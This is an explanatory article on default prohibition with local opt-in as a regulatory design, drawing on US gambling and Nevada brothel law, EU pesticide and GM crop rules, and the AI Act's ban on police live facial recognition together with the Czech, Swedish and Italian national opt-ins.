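# Default prohibition with local opt-in as a way to govern dangerous uses of AI

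## What default prohibition with local opt-in is

Under default prohibition with local opt-in, a central authority bans a dangerous activity throughout its territory but lets each state, region, county or city lift the ban within its own borders. A local government must do this by a formal act and on terms set by the central authority, so the ban stays in force if it does nothing.

Legislators have applied this design to slot machines, brothels and pesticides, and the European Union now applies it to one use of AI. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act (reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya as *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*) forbids police to identify people at a distance in public places as cameras film them. The Act calls this real-time remote biometric identification; when it uses faces, it is usually called live facial recognition. Under *Recital 37* of the Act (on the European Commission's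 site), police may use it only in a member state whose national law expressly allows it, and a state may allow it for some of the purposes the Act permits or for none.

The same arrangement could in principle govern other dangerous uses of AI. Whether it would work depends on how much of an activity stays inside the place that permits it, and on how governments respond once their neighbours permit it. Most of the evidence comes from older fields such as gambling, drugs and farming, because the AI cases are recent.

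### The three parts

The centre is the authority that sets the rule for the whole territory, such as the EU, a federal government or a treaty body. A subunit is a government under that rule, such as a member state, a county or a city. The same government can be both. Nevada, for example, is a subunit under federal gambling law and the centre for its own counties.

The centre's ban is a default prohibition, meaning it applies wherever no subunit has lawfully lifted it. The activity stays illegal if a subunit is deadlocked or uninterested, and anyone who wants it allowed must first persuade a legislature or board.

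An opt-in is a subunit's formal act permitting, in its own territory, something the centre bans by default. The activity then becomes lawful there under central law too. Under a tolerated exception, by contrast, a subunit allows the activity while the centre's ban stays in force but is not enforced. The best-known example of such an exception is state-licensed shops selling recreational cannabis in the United States. A prosecutor can end that toleration by changing policy, whereas a business operating under an opt-in can lose its legal position only if the law or its own permit changes.

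Conditions are the limits the centre places on an opt-in, such as the purposes it may serve, prior approval for each use, reports to the centre and an expiry date. Some schemes have hardly any. If the centre imposes none, it sets only the default and leaves all other decisions to local bodies.

### Slot machines and brothels

The Johnson Act, which the US Congress passed in 1951, bans knowingly shipping a gambling device into a state from outside it (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, section 1172). A state can pass a law exempting itself from the ban, or exempting only a subdivision, such as a county.

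This central ban covers shipment across a state line, so a machine that someone builds and uses inside one state falls outside section 1172, and the state's own law decides whether anybody may play it. The exemption lifts only section 1172. Even in states that have opted in, the next section still requires makers of gambling devices whose business affects interstate commerce to register every year with the US Attorney General, number each machine and keep records for at least five years.

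Congress loosened the scheme in 1962. Since then, a shipment has also been lawful if the machine is going to a licensed gambling establishment where state law permits betting, or if a state statute specifically lists the device as lawful. Neither exception requires the state legislature to mention the federal ban. A state that licenses casinos therefore also makes it lawful to ship machines to them, perhaps without any legislator having considered section 1172. The AI Act prevents this kind of accidental opt-in by requiring an express provision.

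Nevada's prostitution law follows the same pattern at the county level. The Nevada Revised Statutes prohibit both prostitutes and customers from engaging in prostitution "except in a licensed house of prostitution". Section 244.345 sets up a board in each county that can grant licences, attach conditions to them and, after a hearing, suspend or revoke them for cause. The board may not license brothels in a county of 700,000 or more people. Clark County, which contains Las Vegas, was the only county that large, according to a 2019 bill digest from the Nevada Legislature.

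The statute never expressly grants the smaller counties this power. Its list of businesses that need a county licence includes dancing halls, escort services and gambling games, but not brothels. The power is implied by the population cap, which would be pointless if no county could license a brothel. The legislature's lawyers read the section that way in the 2019 digest, and so does at least one county. The licensing board in Nye County's *Bill No 2019 07* (2019) is based on section 244.345, and a Nye County ordinance describes a brothel licence as a revocable privilege personal to its holder.

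The bill summarized in that digest would have removed the population cap and so forbidden brothel licences in every county. It did not become law, and the April 2026 text of chapter 244 still contains the cap. But the counties' power to license brothels comes from the state, so a later legislature could end it.

### What can follow when one place opts in

A spillover is a harm or benefit that falls outside the subunit that permitted the activity. Suppose one state allows slot machines and its neighbour does not. If a resident of the neighbouring state crosses the border, loses the rent money and goes home in debt, that debt is a spillover. So are the wages of people who live in the neighbouring state and work in a casino across the border.

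Regulatory arbitrage means moving or re-describing an activity so that a more permissive rule applies to it. A gambling firm might move to a state that allows gambling, or stay where it is and sell its slot machine as an amusement game.

If the neighbouring legislature sees its residents' money leaving and allows the machines too, and then another state does the same, a race to the bottom may have begun. In such a race, subunits loosen their rules in turn to attract or keep the activity, until all of them are laxer than they would choose together. This can look just like policy learning, in which a government changes its rule because of evidence about how a rule worked elsewhere or earlier. States that legalise within a few years of each other may have copied a success or chased revenue, and it's impossible to tell which from the dates alone.

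### What a designer has to settle

The law must specify which governments can opt in. Under the Johnson Act's original exemption, only a state can lift the ban, even for a single county. Nevada lets county boards decide, except in its largest county, which cannot opt in. Giving the choice to a smaller subunit brings the decision closer to the people who will live with the activity, but a larger share of the effects then reaches people who had no vote in the decision.

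The power to opt in may cover a whole activity or only listed purposes. Article 5 of the AI Act lists purposes, including the search for missing persons. The Johnson Act has no such list, so a state that exempts itself can allow in gambling machines for a casino or a corner bar. A list keeps an exception small only if somebody checks that each use fits it.

It may be hard to choose who should approve individual cases. Under the Johnson Act, nobody approves individual shipments once a state has exempted itself. In Nevada, a licence board rules on each applicant. The board consists of the county commissioners and, in counties with fewer than 700,000 people, the sheriff. Its members know the county well, but they also have a reason to approve applicants because the board sets and collects the licence fees.

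The EU's pesticide law is much stricter about duration and revocation than either American example. Article 28 of *Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009* (2009) bans the sale or use of a pesticide without an authorisation in the member state concerned, with a few exceptions. Article 53 lets a member state set that rule aside in an emergency, for limited and controlled use and for no more than 120 days, if no other reasonable means can contain the danger. The state must immediately inform the Commission and the other member states, and an EU-level decision can stop it from extending or repeating the measure, or force it to withdraw the measure. By contrast, a Johnson Act exemption has no expiry date, and section 1172 gives no federal official the power to cancel one.

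Neighbours are the hardest part to provide for, and most schemes say little about them. The Interstate Horseracing Act of 1978, also in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, is an exception. It deals with bets that people place in one state on a race in another, and bans them unless several parties consent:

- the track that runs the race, which usually needs a written agreement with its horse owners and trainers;
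- the racing commission of the state where the race takes place;
- the racing commission of the state where the betting business accepts the bet.

The betting office must also get approval from every track operating within 60 miles or, if there is none, from the closest track in an adjoining state. Offices in states with a long racing calendar may skip this step on a limited number of days. Anyone who takes a bet in breach of the Act owes damages to the state, the track and the horsemen's group where the race is run. These rules protect the racing business against a neighbour's decision, but a town 10 miles from the betting office with no track of its own has no say under the Act.

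### Schemes that look similar

Under an opt-out scheme, by contrast, the centre permits the activity by default and a subunit can forbid it in its own territory by a formal act. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/412* (2015) gave member states that power over the growing of genetically modified crops. Opt-in and opt-out schemes could end with the activity permitted in exactly the same territories, but they differ in what happens where no government acts.

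A minimum standard lets subunits be stricter than the centre but never laxer, while an opt-in lets them be laxer within limits. One law can contain both. A single paragraph in Article 5 of the AI Act lets member states authorise live facial recognition and also pass laws stricter than the Act.

Central licensing attaches permission to a company wherever it works, while local opt-in attaches it to a place. Slot-machine makers must register annually, which is close to central licensing, but this does not substitute for local opt-in, because a registered maker still may not ship a machine into a state that has not opted in.

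A temporary moratorium is a ban that ends on a set date or after a set event. The activity then becomes lawful everywhere at once, and no subunit can end the ban early for itself. The 120-day pesticide permit works the other way, because the permission expires and the ban returns. A purely local ban has no central rule behind it. If a city forbids its own departments to use facial recognition and the national government has no policy, other cities can decide for themselves.

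Central pre-emption means that a central law displaces subunit laws on the same matter. Nevada's counties, for example, may not tax, license or impose any other requirement on the use of a blockchain (the kind of shared digital ledger that underlies cryptocurrencies), even if they worry about the technology. Every default prohibition also involves some pre-emption, because the central ban overrides looser local rules until a subunit lifts the ban in the proper way.

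These categories blur at the edges. The table classifies some cases where a reader could reasonably hesitate.

| Case | Is it default prohibition with local opt-in? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A US state licenses casinos but has never passed an exemption from the Johnson Act | Yes, in a weak form | Since 1962 the state's own gambling law has been enough to lift the shipping ban for licensed establishments |
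| Brothels in Clark County, Nevada | No | The state bans them and denies this county the power to lift the ban |
| Bets across state lines on horse races | Yes, by joint consent | The ban lifts only if authorities in both states agree, and private tracks hold a veto as well |
| Emergency pesticide permits in the EU | Yes, for a short time | A member state lifts the ban at home for up to 120 days, and the EU can stop a repeat |
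| Genetically modified crops in the EU | No, it is an opt-out | Once the EU has authorised a crop, farmers may grow it unless their state objects |
| State-licensed recreational cannabis in the US | No, it is a tolerated exception | A state licence does not lift the federal ban |
| Blockchain in Nevada's counties | No, it is pre-emption | The state stops counties from regulating, and there is no ban for them to lift |

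### The case for and the case against

The argument for this design is that when nobody knows how much harm an activity will do, a default ban makes those who want to go ahead bear the delay. A uniform ban does too, but it also binds places where people weigh the risk differently or local conditions reduce it, and it gives nobody experience of the activity under supervision. An opt-in lets those places proceed on common terms while others wait and watch. Congress made part of this argument in the findings of the Horseracing Act, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code. It found that the states should have the main responsibility for deciding which gambling is legal within their borders, and that the federal government should prevent one state from interfering with another's gambling policies. The argument for opt-in assumes that most of the harm stays in the places that permit the activity, that local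 authorities can supervise what they permit, and that other governments look at the results. Any of these assumptions could be false for a given activity.

Critics expect that a subunit that keeps the ban may be unable to make it effective, because people travel, goods move and software crosses borders easily. They also expect competition to lead governments to permit things they would rather see everyone refuse, because a neighbour has already taken the revenue or the investment. And they expect the exceptions to become the norm. CDT Europe, a digital-rights group, made that objection while the AI Act was still under negotiation. Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe* quotes its warning that, unless members of the European Parliament pushed back, police facial recognition would become "the rule and not the exception". Critics also object that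 rules will differ from place to place. The AI Act was meant partly to prevent this, since its third recital says that diverging national rules could fragment the market and leave firms less certain of the law. Yet the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* warns that practice on live facial recognition may diverge significantly between member states. The number of states that have opted in isn't enough to show whether the exceptions have become the norm, because a state can have a broad law that its police hardly ever use, or a narrow one under which judges approve every request.

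## Europe's ban on live facial recognition and the national laws that lift it

The EU's ban on live facial recognition by police is a compromise. The European Parliament asked for a total ban on biometric identification in public places, while several member states wanted their police to have more freedom to use it. The negotiators kept the ban as the general rule and added a few narrow exceptions (Magenta, *EU warns Italy over facial recognition*, 2026). The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and by the end of 2026 at least three member states had lifted part of it.

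### What the ban covers

Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act applies only when four conditions are all met. The Future of Privacy Forum explains them using the European Commission's guidelines.

The ban applies only to systems that identify people remotely. These systems compare someone's biometric data, such as the distance between their eyes or the way they walk, with a database of known people, typically from a distance and without that person taking part. Unlocking a phone with a face doesn't count, because the phone only checks that its user is who they claim to be.

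The ban also applies only to systems that work in real time. Under Recital 17 of the Act, these include any system that captures and processes the data without significant delay, so police can't avoid the ban by adding a short delay.

The place must be open to the public, meaning that an undetermined number of people can enter it. Who owns it, whether visitors need a ticket and how many people it can hold don't matter. Football stadiums and airport terminals therefore qualify.

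Finally, the purpose must be law enforcement, and the user must be a law enforcement authority or someone acting on its behalf. Law enforcement here includes preventing crimes and threats to public security, investigating offences, and carrying out sentences.

### What it leaves out

If any of the four conditions is missing, the ban does not apply, although other laws usually do. For example, a shop that scans faces to catch thieves for its own benefit is not acting for the police, so the Act treats its system as high-risk and permits it subject to duties such as human oversight. Data protection law can be a bigger obstacle than the Act. In one case involving the face-search company Clearview AI, the Dutch data protection authority rejected a third party's interest in fighting crime as a legal ground for processing biometric data and imposed a large fine.

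Retrospective searches are also outside the ban. If police take last week's recording from a station and search it for a suspect's face, they are using a high-risk system under the Act, even if the same camera and software could have run the search live. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for such systems to December 2027, as Padella notes in *Il Grande Fratello d'Italia* (2026), a commentary critical of Italy's plans. Until then, the main EU limit on these searches is the Law Enforcement Directive, the data protection law for police. Its Article 10 lets police process biometric data to identify a person only where this is strictly necessary and national law authorises it.

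The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, whoever operates them (Article 2(3)). An intelligence service looking for a spy therefore needs no opt-in, but a camera that police use to find both spies and burglars is not exempt.

A smaller gap concerns missing persons. Some member states treat searches for them as an administrative task rather than part of criminal law, and under the Commission's guidelines such searches fall under the General Data Protection Regulation, not Article 5.

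### How a state lifts the ban

A member state may allow live identification for up to three purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable
- finding or identifying a person suspected or convicted of an offence listed in Annex II of the Act, if that state punishes the offence with a maximum of at least four years in prison

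The national law has to specify which of these purposes the state accepts, which offences count and who approves each use. Under Article 5(5), the state must notify the Commission within 30 days of adopting the rules. A state may also leave out offences that Annex II allows. *Osservazioni e raccomandazioni in materia di utilizzo di intelligenza artificiale* (2026), submitted to Italy's parliament in July 2026, proposed excluding drug trafficking from live searches. Whether an offence meets the four-year threshold depends on each state's criminal code, so the same crime may justify a live search in one country but not in another.

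Even where national law allows live facial recognition, police must meet further conditions before using it. Suppose a state has opted in for abductions and its police want to look for a kidnapped child at a railway station. They must first assess how the system would affect fundamental rights. The assessment describes how, how often and for how long they will use the system, which groups it will affect, what could go wrong, and who will supervise it. They must also register the system in an EU database, though in an urgent case they can do this shortly after they start using it.

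Article 5(3) then requires the police to get approval for each use from a judicial authority, or from an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The authority must weigh the harm the police want to prevent against the intrusion on everyone who walks past, and limit the search to the time, area and people strictly necessary. The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the guidelines relax this limit for terrorist threats, where police may not yet know who they are looking for.

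Police may start using live facial recognition without approval only if getting approval in time is "effectively and objectively impossible", and they must then request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. Two competent people must each confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, for example by making an arrest.

The police must notify the national data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the AI Act in that country, of every use. Both authorities send the Commission annual reports that include the number of requests for approval and their outcomes, and the Commission publishes yearly totals. Those totals should eventually show whether judges ever refuse requests.

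### Prague airport

The Czech Republic was the first country to use this procedure, according to danovky.cz's *Face recognition at airports gets green light from High Court*. Its police had already been scanning faces at Prague's Václav Havel Airport for years, so they did not have to install anything.

Sources disagree on when the scanning began. EDRi's *Czech police forced to turn off facial recognition cameras* gives 2018. Iuridicum Remedium (IuRe), the Czech member of this European network of digital-rights groups, wrote the article. Radio Prague International's *Prague Airport halts facial recognition over EU AI rules* dates the system's launch to 2019, while Expats.cz's *AI facial recognition cleared to return to Prague airport under strict limits* (2026) reports that police installed it in 2015 and refined it in 2019. The software turned the contours of each passing face into a string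 of numbers, called a bio-index, and compared it with those of wanted or missing people.

According to police figures, by the end of June 2025 the system had helped police detain 155 people who were subject to arrest warrants, court-ordered detention or imprisonment, or about two people a month since 2019. It is hard to judge how useful the system has been without knowing how many false matches it produced, or how many of the 155 an ordinary passport check would have caught.

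IuRe challenged the system in 2021. Its lawyers argued that Czech police could process biometric data only if a special law explicitly allowed it, and the group complained to the Czech data protection authority. The authority's inspection took almost four years, and the cameras kept running throughout. The result, which IuRe obtained through a freedom of information request in the summer of 2025, supported the suspicion that the police had broken data protection law.

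Meanwhile the government was preparing to legalise the system. *Biometric surveillance in the Czech Republic* (Trojánek, 2024) describes a bill from the Ministry of the Interior that the government adopted in September 2024. The ministry had not planned to restrict the bill to airports, but did so after comments from civil society groups. The government also cut the time police could keep the faces of unmatched passengers from 90 days to 30.

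When the EU ban took effect in February 2025, no court had approved the airport system. The police kept using it for another six months, which IuRe considers illegal. They announced the suspension only in August, citing changes to Czech law that brought it into line with the AI Act. Those changes required the presiding judge of the High Court in Prague to approve the system's use.

The system's administrator applied for approval in December 2025, and the court granted it that month. The application covered all three kinds of purpose: suspects in serious crimes, missing persons and victims, and threats to life or threats of terrorism. The judge acknowledged that the system seriously intruded on privacy, that it could make people feel constantly watched, and that its mistakes could have discriminatory effects. But the judge found a strong public interest in spotting wanted people at an international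 airport with large crowds and frequent crime.

Much of the court's reasoning concerned where the cameras are. They cover busy points but not the areas where people rest or shop, and the judge thought this enough to prevent blanket monitoring. The court also concluded that less intrusive methods, such as ordinary recordings, border checks and more guards, would not identify people as quickly and accurately.

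The permit can last up to 12 months. The system must be isolated from the internet, and trained staff must assess each match and treat it as a lead that needs further checking. Expats.cz reports that police store data for 90 days. The government's 2024 bill had cut a 90-day period to 30 days for unmatched passengers, but the two figures may refer to different data. IuRe reports in EDRi's *A push back to Czech football club‘s plan to install facial recognition* (2026) that the police had switched the system back on by late May 2026.

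### What the ban changed in Prague

The ban gave the police a reason to stop, which the data protection inspection had not done. It also required a judge to examine the system and give reasons for allowing it, and it put a time limit on the permission. If the 12 months run from the ruling, the police will need a new permit around the end of 2026, and the judge can then ask what the system has achieved.

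Much is the same for passengers, though. After a pause of less than a year, the cameras again scan everyone who walks past and compare each face with a police database. The court approved the application within a month, which could mean that the case was strong or that the court did not examine it closely. One decision is not enough to tell which.

The ban also did not affect other Czech police systems. One compares photographs of unknown people with about 20 million pictures from identity cards and passports. Article 5 does not prohibit this because the search is retrospective, but the data protection authority has found that the system lacks a sufficient legal basis. Police say they use it to identify the dead, among other things. IuRe worries that they could equally use it to identify people at a demonstration.

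Outside the airport, the ban may have deterred a football club, Slavia Prague, even though it doesn't cover clubs. In May 2026 hundreds of Slavia supporters stormed the pitch during a match against Sparta. The club's president, Jaroslav Tvrdík, complained that Slavia had face recognition cameras worth 16 million crowns and was not allowed to use them. He talked of switching them on anyway and paying the fines. He dropped the idea after a meeting at the data protection office, naming the AI Act as the main obstacle and claiming he had been warned of a possible prison sentence.

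Article 5 would have applied in full if Slavia had been acting for the police, but not if it had wanted to identify troublemakers purely for itself. In that case, the obstacle would have been data protection law. IuRe credits European law with keeping face recognition from spreading beyond airports into other Czech public spaces. That is plausible in Slavia's case, but domestic lobbying confined the police's own opt-in to airports. Jan Vobořil of IuRe told the Czech news site Seznam Zprávy that politicians would very likely extend the airport rules to other places, and several have called for cameras in stadiums since the match.

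### The opt-ins so far

Sweden's law is narrower in some respects than the Act requires. According to the Swedish parliament's summary, *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*, police may use the technology to look for a missing person only if they suspect that the person is the victim of a crime, whereas the Act would let them look for anyone who is missing. The Swedish rule on threats also requires a specific person who is about to commit a serious crime, so police can't scan a crowd merely because they fear an attack by somebody unknown.

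Italy's process was longer and more public. The government sent its draft decree to parliament on 24 June 2026 (Camera dei deputati, *Atto del Governo n. 418*, 2026). On 14 July the data protection authority endorsed it subject to conditions. By the end of the month the opposition was demonstrating outside the prime minister's office, and a Commission spokesperson had publicly reminded Italy what the Act forbids. The cabinet approved an amended text on 4 August.

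Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) links the changes to the warning from the EU, but also reports tensions between the governing parties. The Commission may therefore have had some influence, although the Act only requires a state to notify the Commission of its rules after adopting them. In September, the decree was still awaiting publication in the official gazette. Zazoom's *Da oggi la Polizia può usare le telecamere IA* (2026), which relays a story from the news site Fanpage, reports that the rules took effect on 30 September.

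The table sets out these three opt-ins. It is not a complete list of national laws on the subject.

| State | Dates | Purposes | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia | National rules in place by August 2025; first approval at the end of 2025; system running again by May 2026 | All three of the Act's purposes, at international airports | The presiding judge of the High Court in Prague |
| Sweden | In force since 1 July 2026, after a vote in parliament | Victims of certain crimes, and missing persons who may be victims of crime; people about to commit serious violent crimes; people suspected or convicted of crimes that can carry four years or more | A prosecutor or a court |
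| Italy | Cabinet approval on 4 August 2026; reportedly in force since 30 September 2026 | Essentially the Act's three purposes | A prosecutor for prevention and for missing persons and victims; press reports of the final text also describe a check by a judge |

The laws differ most in how long one approval lasts. An Italian approval lasts at most 15 days and can be extended once by another 15, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition*. A Czech permit can last about a year, twelve times as long as a fully extended Italian one. Article 5(3) requires approval for "each use" of a system, and it is a stretch to count a year of continuous scanning as a single use. The Czech court could answer that an airport is a fixed site where the reasons for scanning don't change from week to week. But a longer permit gives a judge fewer occasions to check whether it is still necessary.

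### Can a prosecutor be the independent check?

A prosecutor can grant the permit for live facial recognition in Sweden and under Article 8 of the Italian decree. The AI Act requires the permit to come from a judicial authority or an independent administrative authority, but it doesn't define either term.

A prosecutor asked to approve a search is a trained lawyer outside the police, and can certainly check that the offence is on the list and that the request names a time and a place. But the approving authority must also decide whether the search justifies intruding on thousands of people who have nothing to do with it. A prosecutor who is leading the investigation is badly placed to decide that, because a match would help the case. The Future of Privacy Forum takes the Act's conditions to mean significant oversight by people outside the setting in which police use the system, and on that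 reading it would be hard to accept the lead prosecutor as the only check.

The objection has less force when police are looking for a lost child or trying to prevent an attack, since there may be no suspect yet and no case for the prosecutor to win. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, Article 8 of the Italian decree covers these situations. A police chief or senior commander makes the request, and the chief prosecutor's office in the district capital decides.

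Il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) and Vinciguerra's *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (2026) both report that the final decree includes checks by a prosecutor and a judge. Vinciguerra also reports a stronger role for the data protection authority. The accounts are consistent if the judge's check applies to searches for suspects, where the prosecutor's conflict of interest is greatest. The Swedish parliament's summary does not treat searches for suspects separately, so a Swedish prosecutor can apparently approve one without a judge.

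The check is even weaker in urgent cases. Under the Italian draft, police could switch the system on after only notifying the prosecutor's office orally, and request approval within 24 hours, according to Libero 24x7's *Riconoscimento facciale e IA, il governo accelera e si accende lo scontro*. The Act allows police to start before getting approval in a real emergency, but later review protects people only if police can't keep what they gathered when approval isn't granted.

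Italy's decree is weak on this point. It orders police to delete data they captured without approval, but makes an exception for data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis". The data protection authority had asked the government to define the exception by law, warning of a "substantial weakening" of existing safeguards. The government did not list the cases and only referred to the 2018 decree on police data. Without a definition, police could claim another legal basis for almost anything they wanted to keep. An exception of this kind does have a reasonable use, since police shouldn't have to destroy ordinary security footage they held lawfully just because they also ran an unapproved face search on it.

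### Can a court approve a whole category of people?

The Czech bill of 2024 would have let the court authorise adding "predefined categories of persons" to the reference database, the list against which the system compares faces. Trojánek argues that this removes the Act's central safeguard, because almost anyone could end up on the list without a judge considering them individually.

Under the airport permit, the system compares passengers with a database that the police manage. If the permit covers a category, such as people wanted for serious crimes, police can later add names that no judge has seen. Swedish police, by contrast, must be trying to locate or identify a specific person, and an Italian approval must specify the people sought.

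One argument for the permit is that everyone in the database is a specific person police have reason to find. When the system recognises one of them, it confirms the identity of a targeted individual, as the Act requires. The High Court in Prague considered the system targeted, and the Commission's guidelines include defining the categories of persons concerned as one way to limit a search.

This defence is fairly convincing for people who are subject to an arrest warrant, because a court will often have looked at their case already. It is much less convincing for people whom the police add on their own judgement, for instance as a possible threat. The strength of the defence therefore depends largely on whom the Czech police put in the database. An annual count of approvals would not show this, since one permit would count as one approval however many people were on the list.

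### Does storing faces for a week evade the ban?

Italy's biggest dispute was over Article 10 of the decree, which deals with searches after a crime. According to Magenta, the July draft let police collect the biometric data of people passing through sensitive places such as squares, stadiums and public events, keep it for seven days, and compare it with a suspect's face if somebody committed a crime there.

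The government answered that collecting data and recognising people are separate stages, and that biometric processing would happen only after an offence. Paolucci's *Osservazioni sullo schema di decreto legislativo* (2026), a submission to parliament by a researcher in constitutional law at Bocconi University, quotes the decree's description of these systems as facial recognition "a posteriori", or after the fact. If that description is accurate, Article 5(1)(h) does not apply.

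The data protection authority wanted the decree to state explicitly that police could analyse the data only after a crime, and thought the definition of the places was too broad. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, warned of mass collection of biometric data "contrary to the spirit of European legislation". Another submission to the Italian parliament included a request to remove the whole article. The Commission's spokesperson said the EU did not want AI to monitor people's daily movements in public, calling this "a clear prohibition", but did not say whether storing the data for a week would breach it.

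The government has a good case that the wording of the live ban does not cover delayed matching. A system identifies someone by comparing faces, and if it does not compare them for several days, it is not working in real time. But a lot depends on when the software extracts the biometric data. If cameras record ordinary video and police analyse it only after a crime, the result is a normal security archive with a better search tool. If the software immediately turns every passing face into a bio-index, police have already processed the biometric data of a whole crowd and delayed only the comparison.

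Critics have another argument that doesn't depend on timing. The AI Act separately prohibits building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras, and a week's worth of faces from a public square looks rather like such a database. The government could reply that police would choose the places in advance and so would not be collecting indiscriminately, but that reply gets weaker the more broadly the decree defines the places.

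The August amendments dealt mainly with this issue, according to Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026). Il Giornale reports that the final text rules out permanent biometric archives and requires police to delete images after seven days. The government has conceded a good deal if "images" means ordinary video, but if the term includes bio-indexes, the critics' objection still applies, because a temporary archive can contain everyone who attended a protest that week.

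The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) addressed protests in a report published on 30 September 2026, the day Italy's rules reportedly took effect. Its researchers interviewed police and other experts, observed police work and surveyed the public. The study covers seven countries, according to Interempresas' *La Agencia Europea de los Derechos Fundamentales reclama más controles*. In its summary in *Publications and Data*, FRA calls for limits on identifying people at peaceful assemblies and political gatherings. It also calls for a comprehensive legal basis with defined purposes, independent oversight and an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before police start using remote identification. The summary does not limit these recommendations to live use, so they are relevant to Italy's stored faces as well as Prague's cameras.

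Until the Act's high-risk duties begin in December 2027, people in such an archive are protected mainly by the Law Enforcement Directive and the authorities that supervise it. In a separate report on that directive, published on 9 October 2026, FRA found problems with compliance and with the effectiveness of supervision. The Czech inspection took about 200 times as long as Italy's seven-day storage period.

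## Does it matter which way the default runs?

Suppose ten states may each decide whether to allow an activity. Four of them want it and six don't. Under a default prohibition, the four pass laws to allow it. Under a default permission, the six pass laws to ban it. Either way, the activity ends up legal in the same four states. If governments always knew what they wanted and could act without effort or expense, the default would affect only which of them had to pass a law.

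The argument that the default matters rests on four premises: passing a law takes effort, many governments never act, the side that has to act must also give reasons, and some harms that occur while a decision is pending can't be undone. Each premise is partly true. But evidence from genetically modified crops and alcohol suggests that a default affects when and how governments decide more than what they decide.

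### The four premises

A new law takes drafting, parliamentary time and political effort, so a government with only a mild preference may leave things as they are. A default prohibition puts this burden on those who want the activity allowed. The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) suggests this is preferable because a few firms that each stand to gain a lot can organise more easily than a large public in which each person stands to lose a little. The firms can fund a campaign to lift a ban, but the public may never manage a campaign to impose one.

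But how hard it is to depart from the default also depends on the procedure. American states, for example, lift the federal ban on shipping slot machines to casinos simply by licensing the casinos. And sometimes the organised minority are objectors, who can delay something most residents would welcome.

If a government never acts, the default applies. Economists have found that defaults have large effects on individuals. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea, in *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), found that far more employees of an American company joined its pension plan once the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. A legislature is not much like a busy employee, though, because it has staff, and lobbyists remind it of what it hasn't done. A government may also do nothing because nobody in its territory wants to carry out the activity, in which case the default makes no practical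 difference.

Whoever wants to change the law usually has to explain why. Under a default prohibition, a police force or company has to say what the activity is for and how it will limit the risks. Under a default permission, opponents have to show that the activity does harm, often before anybody has collected evidence. But the default determines only who must act, not what they must prove. A central authority could accept an opt-in without reasons, or demand scientific evidence for an opt-out.

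The last premise is about harm that outlasts a later ban. If a gene from a modified crop has spread to a weed, it may remain there after farmers stop planting the crop. A default prohibition prevents such harm while governments decide. Yet waiting can also do permanent damage, for instance if police fail to find an abducted child. And a permanent harm that can cross borders will reach the states that kept the ban, which is a reason to ban the activity everywhere, with no opt-in. The premise therefore supports local opt-in only where the harm is permanent but stays in one place.

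### Penalty defaults

Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner provided a theory for the third premise in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), which studied the rules that courts apply when a contract doesn't cover some point. The usual advice was to choose the term that most parties would have wanted, which saves them the trouble of writing it down. Ayres and Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a term that one side doesn't want, so that this side has to ask for a different one and reveal what it knows. They called this a penalty default.

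One of their examples is the English case Hadley v Baxendale (1854). A mill had stopped because its crankshaft was broken, and the carrier delivered the shaft to the engineers late. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits, because the carrier could not have foreseen them. Under this rule, a miller who would lose a lot from a delay has to tell the carrier beforehand, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more. If carriers were liable for every loss, the miller could keep quiet, and the carrier would not know which deliveries were urgent.

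A default prohibition can work in the same way. A company that wants to use a dangerous technology usually knows more than the legislature about how often it fails and what it costs. The ban gives the company a reason to share that knowledge, whereas a default permission lets it use the technology without sharing anything.

The analogy to contract law has limits. A company asking for an opt-in has no reason to volunteer bad facts unless the law requires it to. A contract mainly affects the two parties who agreed to it, but an opt-in puts people at risk who had no part in the negotiation. The idea is disputed even within contract law. Eric Posner argued in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* (2006) that the standard examples have other explanations.

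### Why Europe let states refuse GM crops

The EU uses the opposite default for genetically modified (GM) crops, permission with an opt-out for member states. It adopted the opt-out to end a deadlock. Member states vote on each new crop, and often neither supporters nor opponents reach the required qualified majority. After a second vote without a result, the European Commission has to decide, and according to EUbusiness it has little choice in practice but to approve the crop. Some governments responded by using emergency clauses meant for new evidence of risk. EUbusiness reports that eight states, including Germany, Italy and Poland, used them to ban MON810, an insect-resistant maize.

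The European Commission's 2009 political guidelines suggested keeping a common science-based authorisation while letting each state decide whether to grow genetically modified crops, according to a Commission document (2014). Governments took years to agree on how to do this. In March 2012, nine environment ministers, including those of Germany, France and Spain, blocked a Danish compromise. The *GMO Campaign Blog* (2012) of Greens/EFA, a European Parliament group that opposed the plan, called this good news. Under one of the plan's two options, a government would negotiate directly with the company applying for authorisation. A two-stage procedure ended the stalemate (CMS, *Deadlock over GMO Cultivation Ends in European Council*) and became law in March 2015.

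### The two ways to opt out

Under the European Union's Directive 2015/412, a state can ask, without giving a reason, that an authorisation exclude all or part of its territory. It must ask while the application or renewal is pending, and no later than 45 days after the EU's scientific assessment. The Commission passes the request to the company, which has 30 days to object. If the company does not reply, the authorisation excludes that territory.

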